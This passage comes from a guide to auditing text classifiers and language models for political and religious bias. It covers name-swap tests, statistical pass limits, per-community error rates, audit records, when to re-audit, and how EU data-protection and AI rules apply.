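| 3. Name sensitivity | How often does an irrelevant name change the label? | Counterfactual pairs, control versions and repeated runs with one name | Labels change between names more often than between repeated runs, by more than the limit |
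| 4. Directional gap | Do the changes favour one party or community? | Averages for each name, group and main topic, with intervals that allow for the choice of names | Any interval extends beyond the limit |
| 5. Errors on real text | Does the classifier make more mistakes about some groups? | Unedited texts from the place of use, with labels that passed check 2 | A gap in false positives or missed cases may exceed the limit, or there are too few texts to tell |
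| 6. Performance after repair | Did the repair work without causing new errors? | Checks 3 to 5 again, with names and sentences that the developer did not use for the repair | The gap returns with new names, or the classifier fails a check that it passed before |
| 7. Final decision or estimate | Would the remaining errors change what people do or publish? | The decisions or totals, recalculated with human labels for a random sample | A ranking could reverse, or one group loses more harmless comments than the limit allows |

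The first check also prevents an auditor from relying on results from a different task. *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) compared five classifiers with 36,320 human coding decisions about German news. Small, cheap models did well at simpler tasks, such as recognising political articles, but large language models were better at detecting stance on climate policy.

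Asking a model for its own political opinions is no substitute for testing how it labels text. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared eight leading models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. Part of the change may come from replacing a four-point answer scale with yes or no. Still, if a questionnaire can't predict how a model votes, it is unlikely to predict how the model labels other people's statements.

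A classifier that fails check 4 may still be usable for research, because a researcher can correct the totals with a random sample of human labels. This doesn't help a comment site, because correcting its monthly total would not restore the comments that the classifier wrongly removed.

### Setting limits before seeing the results

It is safer to set the limit for passing before seeing the results, based on the smallest difference in predictions that would matter in use. An auditor who has already seen the results can easily choose a limit that the classifier passes.

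Suppose a monitoring team must detect a five-point difference between the Harbour and Meadow parties in the share of news sentences that are negative. If the party names alone shifted the measured difference by 2.5 points in an unknown direction, the team could not do this, however much text it collected. A measured difference of 2.5 points could mean that the coverage was equal and the names produced the whole difference, or that the true difference was five points and the names halved it.

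The limit has to be well below 2.5 points because other errors also blur the result. If the classifier gets 10% of sentences wrong at random, a true difference of five points shrinks to four. With 10,000 sentences per party, each from a different article, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The team therefore needs

4 ≥ 2 × limit + (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.7

which gives a limit of about one point. The limit counts twice because the name effect could create a false difference or hide a real one. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm to about 2.5% even when the name effect is at its limit. The 0.84 gives the team an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference when the name effect hides as much as the limit allows. The team then reports only measured differences above about 2.4 points (1 + 1.96 × 0.7). With 5,000 sentences per party, the limit would fall to about 0.6 points.

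To test the classifier against the one-point limit, the team puts each party name in turn into the same 10,000 sentences. If the swap changes the label in 4% of them, the 95% interval extends about 0.4 points on either side of the measured gap.

| Measured name-driven gap | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | −0.1 to 0.7 | Pass |
| 0.8 points | 0.4 to 1.2 | Not yet a pass, so test more sentences |
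| 1.6 points | 1.2 to 2.0 | Fail |

The whole confidence interval for the gap has to fit within the limit. If the team instead passed every classifier whose gap was not statistically significant, a small test would be the easiest to pass. If the news mostly names politicians instead of parties, the team should test all the politicians who are often covered and weight each by how often they appear.

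A comment site needs a different limit. It might allow itself to wrongly hold back at most two more of every 100 harmless comments about one faith than about another. If the false positive rates are around 5%, the site needs more than 900 harmless comments about each faith to show that it meets this limit, even if the measured rates are equal. Collecting that many comments about a small community may take months.

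### When the average passes and a community fails

Suppose a site tests a classifier on 9,300 harmless comments and allows a false positive rate of up to 5%. The classifier flags 3% of the 9,000 comments about large communities and 20% of the 300 comments about a small one. Its overall rate is 3.5%, so it passes despite the high rate for the small community.

The model that Singh and colleagues assessed classified 88% of its test comments correctly. Only 0.12% of the training comments mentioned Islam. If such comments were equally rare in the test set of about 3,500, there were only about four of them, and the model could have got all four wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy.

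A classifier has to pass for each community separately, on enough texts to make the result informative. If it makes no mistakes on 30 harmless comments about a community, its actual false positive rate for that community could still be nearly 10%. The auditor should list such a community as untested. A classifier that passes a test for one kind of bias also still needs testing for others. Das and colleagues found that Bengali datasets with less gender bias often produced significant bias by religion or nationality.

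### When equal treatment produces unequal errors

Suppose a classifier ignores names, but wrongly flags half of the harmless comments that quote reports of violence and 2% of other harmless comments. If 10% of harmless comments about one faith quote such reports, compared with 2% for another, the false positive rate is 6.8% for the first faith and 3.0% for the second, even though swapping the names never changes a label.

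The site could make the rates equal by using a higher threshold for comments that name the first faith. But then it might hold back a sentence about one faith and publish the same sentence about the other. It can't meet both standards until the classifier gets better at distinguishing quoted reports from threats, so the audit plan should specify which standard takes priority.

Moderators would find it hard to defend different thresholds for different faiths to someone whose comment was removed while an identical one stayed up. Keeping one threshold and sending flagged comments that quote violence to a human moderator seems the better compromise. For a researcher comparing totals, unequal error rates are a more serious problem than different thresholds.

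### What to record

The record should let someone else repeat the audit and see what it left out. It needs:

- the exact model version, the dates of the test, the full prompt with any worked examples, and the threshold or temperature
- every name, community term and sentence, the rules for choosing them, and the swaps that someone rejected
- the number of annotators, the languages they read, the instructions they followed, whether they saw the names, and their agreement on each group
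- the result of every repeated run as well as the average
- every refusal, unreadable answer and failed check, including failures that a repair later fixed
- the communities, languages and topics that nobody tested, or tested with too few texts

An audit should record missing answers, because refusals can create a false gap between names. If a model refuses to label the harshest sentences about one leader and the auditor counts each refusal as neutral, that leader's coverage will look milder than it is. In Barmettler's study, 90 of the 5,184 planned questions could not be asked because an official booklet lacked the necessary chapter. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the questions in the main test, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison and analysed its refusals separately.

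An audit should also record results for each language separately. When models voted on referendums, their consistency across Switzerland's four national languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4. That test didn't cover labelling, but an auditor still shouldn't assume that a classifier that passes in German will also pass in French.

Publishing the test sentences makes an audit easier to repeat but lets developers train on them. Puschmann and Meyer avoided this problem by collecting new German articles instead of using well-known English datasets. An auditor can publish some of the sentences and keep the rest private for the next test.

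### When to repeat the audit

An election brings new candidates and topics, and may move a party from opposition into government. If the governing coalition scored low in the Polish audit because it was in power, a change of government could reverse the gap without any change to the classifier.

When a party changes leader, the name that appears most often in its coverage changes too. The new leader's name may be absent from the classifier's training data, or linked there to an earlier job or scandal. An auditor can test the names of likely successors before a leadership contest ends, so that the monitoring team knows whether to expect a jump in its figures.

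Auditors also need to repeat the audit after any change of model, prompt or threshold, because changing the base model alone reversed the bias in some of the Bengali tests. News sites that use Perspective will need a replacement when the service closes, and they can infer little about the replacement from Perspective's results.

A company may also change a commercial model without renaming it. Puschmann and Meyer repeat a warning that unwanted behaviour in language models can appear suddenly and without explanation. An inexpensive precaution is to run the same 1,000 counterfactual pairs every week. If more labels change from one week to the next than between two runs on the same day, the user should repeat the full audit.

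### Political and religious data in EU law

Some of these checks use personal data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, which are specially protected in the EU under Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Processing of special categories of personal data*. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Special Category Data* explains that organisations may process such data only in limited circumstances, including with explicit consent, for some scientific research, or when people have clearly made the information public themselves, such as a politician's party.

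In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can fall under Article 9 of the GDPR even if they reveal a protected trait only indirectly. A classifier's guess about which party a named user supports can therefore count as protected data, as can annotators' answers to a questionnaire about their political views. A basic name-swap test can avoid the problem by using invented names in invented sentences, which reveal nothing about real people.

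The EU's AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems special permission to use protected data to find and correct bias. A provider is an organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that permission with Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It also covers providers of other systems and deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work.

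For systems that are not high-risk, protected data may be used only when strictly necessary to detect or correct a bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A bias that makes a filter wrongly remove believers' comments probably qualifies, because it restricts their freedom of expression. It is less clear whether a bias qualifies if it merely makes a study's classifier overstate one party's negative coverage.

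Article 4a also sets conditions that affect how an audit works:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job. An organisation should therefore try tests with invented names first.
- The organisation must restrict reuse of the data, control and document access, and use strong privacy protection such as pseudonyms.
- No other party may receive or access the data. An outside auditor can write the tests and receive the totals, but the organisation may have to run them itself. The wording doesn't settle whether a contractor working on its behalf counts as another party.
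- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. For repeat audits, it can keep the totals and invented sentences, but not necessarily the original comments.
- Its records must explain why it needed the protected data and why other data would not have been enough.

An independent researcher who is neither a provider nor a deployer can't rely on Article 4a and needs another exception, such as the one for research. The rest of the GDPR still applies in either case.

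The GDPR may also change. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their position on a set of amendments, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI, as White reported a day later in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

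According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the European Commission's proposal includes a new exception for AI that applies only when an organisation does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains anyway. An audit that deliberately sorts comments by religion would not fit that exception.

### Which duties apply to a text classifier

The AI Act places few specific duties on providers and deployers of most opinion classifiers. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Article 4a permits them to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk, but expressly does not require it.

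Stricter duties depend on a system's purpose. A text classifier can be high-risk if, for example, it is used to screen job applications or intended to influence how people vote. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary comment moderation or media monitoring. From 2 December 2027, providers of listed systems must examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct it. For systems already in use by then, the duties apply only after a significant change in design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

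The Act also bans some systems that infer people's political opinions or religion, and has special rules for emotion recognition. Both provisions apply only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, so they don't cover a classifier that reads text.

The amended AI Act has a separate exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A classifier that a political scientist trains may qualify, but a commercial language model doesn't become exempt just because a researcher writes the prompt.

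The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, may be more relevant to comment moderation. It requires all but small companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but not a separate error rate for each party or faith.
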